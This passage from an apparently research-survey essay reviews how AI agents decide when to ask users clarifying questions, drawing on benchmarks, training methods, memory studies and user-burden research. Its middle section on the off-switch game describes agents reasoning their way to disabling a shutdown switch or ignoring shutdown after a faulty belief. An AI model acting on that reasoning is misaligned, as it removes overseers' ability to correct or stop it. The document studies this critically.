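where $V(b)$ is the expected result of the best action given the agent's present beliefs $b$, and $V(b_y)$ is the expected result after answer $y$. In the sales report example, $V(b)$ is −18 minutes and a clear answer raises it to 0, so the question has a net value of 13. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a positive one.

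An agent can also follow a simpler rule and ask until its confidence passes a fixed level, but this rule ignores how serious a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game, where naming the right animal earned 1 point, and a diagnosis task, where naming the right disease earned 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both. Their agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the fixed-confidence rule would have stopped it.

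They also tested flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent did at least as well as the best competing rule in 18 of the 20 combinations of task and question penalty, even though the researchers had tuned the competing rules separately for each combination. The two exceptions came at the highest penalties in the combined animal and disease task. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, the agent scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The agent probably overestimated how much its questions would help, because with accurate estimates it should have done at least as well on average as one that never asked.

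In these experiments, the researchers modeled the demand on the user's attention only as a fixed penalty per question, and they chose its size themselves. They regard measuring the actual burden on people as a separate and difficult problem.

A user can also correct an agent after it acts. If the agent drafts a paragraph and the user can see at a glance that it's wrong, the mistake may waste ten minutes instead of 60. A guess that is 70% likely to be right then wastes three minutes on average, less than the five minutes a question takes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that compares asking first with acting and being corrected. In tests where a small language model answered ambiguous questions, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections for this method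 but increased it for all the others.

They also gave the new agent household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who prefers non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. Given examples of some people's preferences, it satisfied 59% of those people's preferences and 56% of other people's. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, the new agent satisfied about half, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. A *simulated user*, a language model given the hidden preferences, provided all the answers. Real people may answer less consistently, because they forget what they want and sometimes change their minds.

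Some earlier methods chose the question that would most reduce the agent's uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that this can favour questions whose answers don't matter for the task. An agent might be very unsure whether a report is for the sales director or the finance director, but if both want the same report, it has no reason to ask.

### A confident agent doesn't ask

Every version of the rule depends on the agent's estimate of its chance of being wrong. Suppose that, in the first example, the agent is 99% sure that the user wants a column, but agents in its position are right only 70% of the time. It calculates that guessing will lose 0.6 minutes on average and goes ahead, when the true average loss is 18 minutes. If the agent is certain, it calculates an expected loss of zero however serious a mistake would be, so raising the stakes doesn't make it more cautious.

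Language models seem prone to this. Dong and colleagues found that the two models' stated probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where a mistake would matter more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, when left to decide when to ask, asked very few questions once they set its reasoning effort above "low". It seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

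Part of the problem may be that agents usually report a single confidence figure. An agent shopping for a shirt could be unsure because dozens of shirts fit the description, or because the user didn't mention a size. Only the missing size is clearly a reason to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models report separately how confident they were in the next action and how incomplete the request seemed. The agent asked for clarification whenever the incompleteness score passed a threshold.

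Matsnev tested this on two sets of tasks, half of them deliberately missing information. He used a score that rewards asking about the incomplete tasks and penalises asking about the complete ones. On the household tasks, the average score across five models was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure. However, the method relies on the model's own report, so it can't help when a model reports high confidence in a wrong interpretation of a request.

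### Several agents and one person

When several agents put questions to the same person, one agent's question can delay another's. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled a manager with several agents, each handling a different purchase and each lacking one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question to the manager, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. After asking, the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

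Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all. Let $\rho$ be the probability that they do, and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds the answer if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{\rho\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-\rho+\rho\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $\rho = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, and after further failures to 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%.

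Suppose the agent has already asked and has nothing else to do. An answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the manager is available half the time. A successful search saves the cost of the answer and an average wait of two periods, or 3 in total. If a search costs 0.1, it is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failures. If the agent has not yet asked, when it should do so depends on the cost of notifying the manager. If that cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If it is 8, the agent should ask only after three failures.

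An agent can be better off asking earlier when it has other work to do. Suppose the records contain the answer half the time and a single search shows whether they do. Notifying the manager costs 1, and the other costs stay the same. With no other work, the agent's average cost is 3.10 if it searches first and 3.30 if it asks first. With one period of other work, the average is 3.60 if it searches first and 3.55 if it asks first. The work makes the difference because the manager may answer while the agent is doing it, whereas a search would delay the work. Asking first raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, but an agent that asks more often is not necessarily using her time badly.

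Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents have questions waiting, no ranking that gives each question a priority based on its own task can always be optimal for the manager to follow. They show this with three purchases. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for purchase A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The records have a 75% chance of containing the answer for A and a 10% chance for B, but only the manager can answer the question for C. She is always available, and one search shows whether the records contain an answer.

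| Purchases waiting | Total cost if she answers A first | Total cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A, the urgent question, first. If C is waiting too, she should start with B, even though A and B are unchanged. While she answers B, A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves her free to deal with C.

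Working out the best plan exactly takes too long for large groups. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem for each task alone and for every pair of tasks, and use the results to estimate how much the tasks delay one another. They tested this method on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Compared with three common rules, it saved the following:

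| Rule | Average saving |
|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 28.7% |

Most of this saving comes from each agent deciding sensibly whether to search or ask. When agents did this but ignored one another, the cost was only about 1% higher than with the new method. Coordination became more valuable as the manager took on more agents, and it saved 12% with 48 tasks. So someone who runs three or four agents would gain more from good individual decisions than from coordination.

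Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks, with a scripted manager. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method saved 11% compared with agents that ignored one another. That figure comes from ten groups of four tasks, and the saving varied widely between groups. The models made no mistakes, so the trial tested when they asked questions, not whether they could notice a gap. The theoretical model also assumes that every answer is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess, although guessing is often the main alternative to asking.

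### Why an agent might accept correction

An agent that already has a complete plan may still need to decide whether to let someone stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether its plan would help her. It can switch itself off, carry out the plan without giving her a chance to intervene, or propose the plan and wait for her to let it continue or switch it off.

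Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 60 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −100. Going ahead is worth 42 − 30 = 12 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human knows which case applies, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 42 on average, 30 more than going ahead. That difference is the value of the information her decision provides.

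That gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the chance that the plan is good rises to 99%, waiting gains only 1, and at 100% it gains nothing. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. At 70%, waiting is still worth 38.4, far more than going ahead. At 99%, waiting is worth 56.4 and going ahead 58.4, so the robot does better by not giving her the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

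They also derive a general formula. Suppose that the robot's beliefs about the plan's value $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the human allows a plan of value $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$. The robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision depends on whether the plan is good. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose.

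The game includes no penalty for using the human's time. If each proposal lowered her payoff by 5, the robot in the 99% case would act without waiting for her approval, even if she never made a mistake, because waiting gains only 1. An agent that tries not to waste its user's attention will therefore stop submitting its plans sooner than the robot in the game would.

### When the reason to defer runs out

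Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this approach between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. The institute objects that an agent unsure of what people want would do better to study them until it is sure than to obey them. After that, it has no more reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. If the robot can learn about the human's wishes in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

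People mainly want an off switch in case an agent has learned the wrong thing about what they want. An agent that is confident in a wrong conclusion has no more reason to stop than one that has learned correctly. One reply is that an agent that has correctly learned what people want will do it, so nobody will need to stop it, but this doesn't address the case where the learning has gone wrong.

Carey (2017) worked through such a case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the agent believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the human's instructions can't change the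 agent's choice and have no value of information for it.

The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the human could gain from the agent even if everything else went perfectly. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to follow it. If the designers instead program the agent to obey the instruction whatever it believes, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, and gets an average payoff of 0.9. But the problem returns if the agent can find a way to avoid receiving the instruction.

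Carey concludes that uncertainty alone can keep an agent under control only if the agent is uncertain about everything that could matter. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such an agent respects shutdown under four conditions, including that the human never requests a shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Neither of these is safe to assume in an office, where a user may cancel a job by mistake or because of a phone call the agent doesn't know about.

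Uncertainty may still be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that an agent with no uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human's reasoning is imperfect. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent separate goals in a strict order. Safety goals, such as preserving the off switch, come first, and the agent considers the task only when choosing among options that satisfy them. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain to accept a shutdown, but someone has to write down and rank the safety goals. A user can do something similar on a small scale by telling an agent always to stop when she says so, whatever it thinks of her reasons.

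### Asking for information and asking for permission

An agent that asks "Shall I refund this customer?" may be requesting information or permission. If it doesn't know whether the customer returned the goods, it needs information. If it knows that she did, but company policy lets only a manager approve refunds above $500, it needs the manager's permission. The second case calls for escalation, which depends on who has the right to decide.

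The value-of-information rule works well for the request for a fact but badly for the request for permission. Suppose that the agent is 99% sure that the manager will approve a refund, and that a wrong refund would take 60 minutes to sort out. The expected loss from acting without asking is 0.6 minutes, so under the rule the agent shouldn't ask. But the company gave the manager the right to decide, and the agent doesn't gain that right by being able to predict his decision. One could add a large penalty for acting without permission, but the agent would still have to know which decisions carry the penalty, and it can't work that out from probabilities and losses.

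Requests for information and requests for permission also differ in what can replace an answer. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent that finds the missing specification in old records can withdraw its question. But if an agent needs a manager's permission for a refund and finds that he approved ten similar ones last month, it has learned only what he is likely to say. It still has to ask, unless he has also said that similar refunds need no further approval. If nobody replies, the agent can guess at missing information when the stakes are low, but if it asked for permission, it should wait or do only the parts of the job it already has permission to do.

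Companies can blur this distinction when they are short of staff. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. That makes sense for cases the agent escalates because it is unsure, since staff time is scarcer. But a staff shortage doesn't justify letting the agent decide cases that only a particular person may decide.

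Users and developers have to turn this into instructions that an agent can follow. Horvitz noted that people can set the thresholds directly without assigning a value to every outcome, although any threshold they choose implies such values. If a user tells an agent to ask unless it is 95% sure, and a question takes her five minutes, she is in effect treating a typical mistake as equivalent to losing 100 minutes. That is probably too cautious for the wording of an email and much too lax for deleting the only copy of a file. She could give the agent one threshold for ordinary work and a separate rule for steps that are hard to undo. She would also need to list the decisions that belong to someone else, because the agent can't work out that list from its own uncertainty.

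## Benchmark experiments: how much questions recover when instructions are incomplete

A rule for when to ask helps only if the agent notices that information is missing, asks about the right thing and then uses the answer. Several 2026 studies tested these steps by removing information from tasks that agents could otherwise do.

### Removing information and letting the agent ask

The researchers start with a task that has a complete description and an automatic check of the result, such as "Export all March orders over $500". They take out a detail, such as the $500 threshold, and let the agent question a simulated user that still has the original wording. They then compare the success rate with the full description ($S_{\text{full}}$), with the stripped one and no questions ($S_{\text{strip}}$), and with the stripped one plus questions ($S_{\text{ask}}$). The share of the loss that questions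 recover is

$$\frac{S_{\text{ask}} - S_{\text{strip}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{strip}}}$$

If an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks with complete instructions, 40% with incomplete instructions, and 70% with incomplete instructions when it can ask questions, then asking recovers three quarters of the loss.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) applied this design to 500 bug reports from real software projects. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to leave out details such as the error message or the steps to reproduce the bug. A coding agent that couldn't ask questions fixed 43.8% of the bugs when given the full reports, but 23.7% when given a sample of 700 rewritten reports.

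In a separate test on 250 stripped reports, another model wrote questions before the coding agent started work. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report.

| Who wrote the questions | Questions per bug | Bugs fixed | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 69% |
| A model with 8 billion parameters, trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% | 75% |
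| Nobody (full report) | 0 | 41.6% | 100% |

The small trained model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to three bugs out of 250, which could easily be chance. Vijayvargiya and colleagues correctly describe its result as 88% of what the agent achieved with full reports, but the agent had already reached 54% without asking anything.

Only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and from the trained model asked for something that the stripped report lacked and the full one contained. The rest asked for information that the user had already given or that the full report didn't contain either. People who report a bug can usually copy an error message or give their Python version, but they probably can't say in what order the program's internal components run. Asking more questions didn't reliably help, because the user could answer a smaller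 share of them.

The trained model differed from GPT-5 mainly in what it asked about. About 26% of its questions concerned the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For a report about stray spaces in a PDF, it first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were in an intermediate file or came from the typesetting program, which few users would be able to answer. In another case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while the trained model asked no questions.

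Its training rewarded questions that the user could answer. When the researchers trained it without that reward, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's information. That may explain part of the drop, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to account for 31 fewer fixed bugs.

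### Which gaps need a question

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 285 tasks by removing details from the instructions in three existing test sets, whose tasks can require many steps. One set covers the use of software tools, one covers office work in a simulated company, and one covers code repair.

They also checked whether each missing detail mattered by having agents attempt the task several times without it. Agents always failed some tasks, got mixed results on others, and reliably worked out the missing detail in the rest. The test includes all three kinds, so an agent can ask too many questions as well as too few.

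The table gives results for 100 tool-use tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full instructions | Stripped | Stripped, with questions | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

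Questions recovered between 43% and 67% of the loss. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had already solved at least once. A model that solved a hard task by luck would sometimes fail on another try, even with full instructions.

How much questions helped depended on what was missing. When the missing detail was background, such as the meaning of a piece of jargon, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the tasks without asking, and being able to ask didn't improve on that. When it was a rule or threshold, the model solved 37% without asking and 78% with questions. When it was an input, such as which file to use, the figures were 41% and 84%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about a dozen background tasks. Still, the pattern fits Arbel and Hoffman's finding that language models fill customary gaps well and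 do worse when the parties wanted something unusual. A model can't infer a $500 threshold from custom if it was one person's choice.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when it believes the user's time is scarce. They added one of three notes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. The last column gives the average share of each tool-use task that the agent completed.

| What the note said about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Share completed |
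|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 64.9% |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| No note | 186 | 62.6% |
| Very busy executive, so interrupt only to avoid a failure | 124 | 56.0% |
| No way to ask | 0 | 39.3% |

With the executive, the agent's 124 questions raised the result by 16.7 points. With the waiting user, it asked 142 more questions and gained another 8.9 points, so the questions it held back from the executive were, on average, less useful. It asked about once per attempt when the gap in the instructions was fatal and the user was waiting, and about once in five attempts when the gap was harmless and the user was busy.

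This roughly follows the value-of-information rule. A short note in the agent's instructions was enough to produce it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit interruptions. But the executive existed only in that note, so the experiment can't show whether a real executive would have accepted 124 questions.

### When the answer arrives

An agent preparing a quarterly report might take 30 steps to build a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 of the tasks from which Pu and colleagues had removed details and prevented the agent from asking questions. They then supplied the missing detail at a chosen point, in a message that read like an afterthought from the user. They set that point as a percentage of the steps the agent took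 when it had full instructions.

| Success rate | Detail never given | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal missing | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use, input missing | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal missing | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input missing | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

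In tool use, an early answer about the goal recovered almost all of the lost performance, but the same answer after 30% of the steps recovered only a quarter of it. Everything an agent does depends on the goal, so a wrong guess spoils all the work that follows. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through the task. That seems too late, since in their own results most of the gain in tool use was gone by the 30% mark.

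They also claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The only sizeable drop of that kind in the table is for missing inputs in tool use, where agents scored 25% with a very late answer and 33% with no answer. In code repair, even the latest answers helped. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the differences between neighbouring columns mean little. In the simulated office, timing made no clear difference, probably because agents rarely succeeded there even with full instructions.

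The researchers let agents decide whether and when to ask questions in 100 office sessions per model, and the questions came late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

How often an agent asks questions in one experiment is a poor guide to how often it will ask in a real office. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-asker and Gemini 3 Flash an under-asker. Pu and colleagues ran the same three models on a different selection of tasks from the same simulated office, with some changes to the set-up, and the models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts. The order of the models was the same in both experiments, but the rates were very different.

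### Gaps that appear only during the work

Agents often can't ask everything at the start, as the timing results suggest they should, because they can't yet know what to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), human experts put 1,131 gaps into 300 code-repair and database tasks, three to five in each. In one task, the user asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Other gaps are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California that names schools in the south.

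Most of these gaps become visible only once the agent looks at the data or the code. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions covering 61% of the gaps when it had full access to the databases, and 11% when it had only the written request. So an agent should probably confirm the goal before doing much work, then look through the data or code and ask about the remaining details as they come up.

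Agents did badly when they had to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the code repairs when it had all the information from the start, but just under 40% and about 10% when it had to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5% on the database tasks.

These falls are much steeper than in Pu and colleagues' study, partly because the test is stricter. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and the designers kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing. If a task has four gaps and the agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it will do so at least once 36% of the time. The 36% figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's actual result on the databases. An agent can be fairly good at noticing any one gap and still fail most tasks that have several.

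To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues also score the questions themselves. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. The score combines them as

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall and 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

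Models can do badly on this test in different ways. On the databases, 55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were relevant, but they resolved only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. The formula treats precision (the share of questions that are relevant) and recall (the share of gaps resolved) alike. But a user who would lose two hours to a wrong guess and five minutes to a needless question would much prefer Gemini's irrelevant questions to GPT-5.3-Codex's unresolved gaps.

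### Training agents to ask

Training mostly rewards models for answering, so developers may have to teach them to ask clarifying questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) worked with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and a set of questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous.

Prompting alone worked poorly. When told to ask a clarifying question before every answer, the model did so, but its answers were worse than when it never asked. When allowed to choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than asking at random. Training it to imitate example conversations improved its answers, but it then never asked for clarification.

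The untrained model also worded its questions poorly. In one example, a simulated user wanted "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered 2018 and 2019. The untrained model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. After training, it asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and gave the right figure.

The training method, called CIGAsk, gives two rewards besides the one for a correct answer. The first measures how much the user's reply helped. An unchanging copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with the reply and without it, and the reward is proportional to

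$$\log P(y^* \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without it})$$

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the difference is about 1.39. If the user just repeats herself, the difference is close to zero. The second reward gives the model 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

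After training, the model asked clarifying questions for 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Without the second reward, it asked for only 17% of the ambiguous ones. Without the first reward, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

Asking questions on 26% of clear requests is a high rate when most requests are clear. Out of 1,000 requests with this mix, 160 would be ambiguous and the model would ask about 140 of them. It would also ask about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. An agent whose users mostly write clear instructions needs a very low false-alarm rate to avoid annoying them.

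Larger models may need less training than this suggests. Matsnev changed only the prompt, asking the agent to rate how incomplete a request seemed. This gave the best results on shopping tasks with all five models he tried and on household tasks with four of them.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a reward similar to the first one in CIGAsk to customer-service tasks. A separate model monitored the agent's actions and could ask the user a question after any of them. Across five agents, it raised success by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task. When the reward was instead based on whether another language model judged the questions to be good, one agent's success rate was 13.2%, compared with 15.4% without any questions.

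Deng and colleagues also found that the simulated user affected what the model learned. If the user revealed its whole goal in reply to a generic question, the model could earn the reward without learning to ask anything specific. They therefore trained it with a user that gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Trinh and colleagues report that training on a version of their score also improved a model with 32 billion parameters, and that what it learned in one kind of task carried over to the other.

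### Whether an agent remembers the answer

Long-term trading partners can rely on what they have already settled. Hadfield and Bozovic interviewed a clothing manufacturer and its customers, who knew what would happen to a half-finished order because they had been through it before. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be to correctly apply a user's earlier answer months later, but there is little evidence on how well agents do this.

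In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) created 100 simulated users, each with three preferences about how an agent should work with them, such as short replies with the main points at the end. Each user brought the agent 20 problems from each of five problem sets, one problem per session, and corrected the agent whenever it ignored a preference. After every session the agent wrote notes for the next one.

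With notes, an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B needed about two corrections per session instead of three, and the share of problems that ended with a right answer rose from 42% to 46%. Most of the drop in corrections came in the first five sessions. A smaller model did slightly worse with notes until the researchers trained it to write better notes.

They also had 19 people work with agents for three sessions each. By the third session, a typical conversation about code took six turns with memory and ten without. But participants found that a remembered preference worked less well than one they had just restated, and that memory helped less when the sessions covered different kinds of work.

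An agent can apply a user's preference for short replies nearly everywhere, but a decision about a particular case is harder to reuse because the agent has to work out which other cases it covers and whether it still holds. A user who let an agent delete one client's old invoices may not want it to do the same for another client, or for the first client after a tax inspection has begun.

Other memory benchmarks cover parts of this problem. *Memora*, the test set in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), requires agents not to rely on memories that later sessions have invalidated. The rules for building memories in *DyadMem* (2026) give the user's standing instructions their own category and forbid storing anything the assistant made up to fill a gap. The second rule matters because an agent that guesses it may delete invoices, and then records the guess as a fact, has added a term the user never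 agreed to. By contrast, *PERMA* (2026) gives its top mark to replies that use past preferences confidently and make no further requests, which could teach an agent not to check whether an old answer still applies.

An agent that reliably remembered answers could save the principal a lot of time. In the earlier example of a task with 40 unusual cases, each with a 2% chance of arising per run, a principal who spends five minutes on every question would spend 200 minutes over 50 runs. If the agent never had to ask about the same case twice, she would spend about 127. But if the agent misapplied a single answer and the mistake took two hours to repair, she would lose more than the 73 minutes she had saved.

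### What simulated users and deleted details leave out

Almost all of these results depend on a simulated user who is always available, never tires of answering and can consult the original instructions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues assumed that the user knows exactly what is in the full bug report, and they acknowledge that a real user may know more or less. In Trinh and colleagues' test, the user replied "irrelevant question" to any question that didn't address a gap in the instructions. No real coworker would do this, and it gives the agent an unusually clear signal. Mehri and colleagues dropped coding from their main experiment because the simulated user didn't behave as intended on coding tasks.

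Simulated users also differ in how much they reveal when asked a vague question. Some may give all the missing information and others none, so the same agent could do well in one study and badly in another. The share of the loss that an agent recovers is therefore best compared within a study. None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, the models in Yao and colleagues' hold-up game, and newer models may ask better questions.

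Deleting a detail from an instruction leaves an unusual kind of gap, because the missing detail exists somewhere and has a single correct value. Such a gap may also be easier to notice than the ones people leave on their own. Pu and colleagues found that agents could do worse when a detail was replaced with vague words, such as "the file", than when it was deleted, because the vague wording tended to lead them to guess confidently. But their 285 tasks contain only deletions. Trinh and colleagues' ambiguous and contradictory requests are closer to the ones people ordinarily make.

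Some deletions leave no visible gap. If "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "Find all users", the request still makes sense and an agent has no reason to ask anything. Pu and colleagues reasonably removed such cases, because it would be unfair to mark the agent wrong. Outside a benchmark, however, people leave out conditions they take for granted and still get the wrong list. The taxi company and the car seller in Macaulay's example also took something for granted, as each was sure what would happen if a car turned out to be defective.

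Deleting details from instructions can't create a gap that nobody foresaw, because someone has to know about a detail to delete it. In a box-carrying test, the simulated user would have a note on whether the agent may move the vase. A real user might never have thought about the vase, so she would have to decide when the agent asked, perhaps after calling the landlord. The hospital doctors Frydlinger and Hart describe faced this kind of gap when the pandemic arrived. To test an agent on an unforeseen gap, researchers would have to change the situation halfway through a task, give the user no prepared answer, and find a way to judge whether the agent and user handled it well.

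## User burden: what questions cost the people who answer them

Simulated users can't show how much a question burdens someone, because a language model playing the user has no work of its own to interrupt. The decision models represented the burden of each question as a single amount, such as five minutes. For a real person, the burden has several parts, and some of them can't be measured in time.

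Suppose an agent is writing a client report while its user checks a budget, and the agent asks her which currency to use for the report's totals.

| Cost | In this example | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | She leaves the budget and later has to find her place again | A question that arrives in the middle of a calculation |
| Reading | She works out what the agent means and why it is asking | Jargon, or several questions in one message |
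| Working out an answer | She looks up what the client used last year | Missing files or expertise |
| Waiting | The report is late because she was in a meeting when the agent asked | An agent with nothing else to do in the meantime |
| Forming a preference | She has never thought about it and now has to decide | Options that each have real advantages |

Reducing one burden on the user may not reduce another. If an agent holds its question until a user has finished working on a budget, it avoids interrupting her, but if the question is about what her client wants and she doesn't know, she still has to find out.

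### Interrupted work

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager answering emails after a holiday. Each person answered 12 emails without interruption, 12 while a "supervisor" interrupted every two minutes with questions about human resources, and 12 while the supervisor asked about other things, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The times below exclude the interruptions, and the ratings run from 1 to 20.

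| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

In a study by Mark and colleagues, people who were interrupted while answering emails finished faster and made no more mistakes. The researchers think they sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that this made them more stressed. An employer who only timed the work would conclude that the interruptions did no harm. The topic of the interruption made no clear difference to how long the work took, so an agent can't assume that a question places little burden on the user just because it concerns the work on their screen.

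One agent usually asks questions far less often than every two minutes. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less than one question per attempt, even when it believed the user was waiting to answer. Someone running several agents might be asked at closer to that rate. Each part of the experiment lasted only about 20 minutes, too short to show whether people get used to interruptions or wear out after weeks of them.

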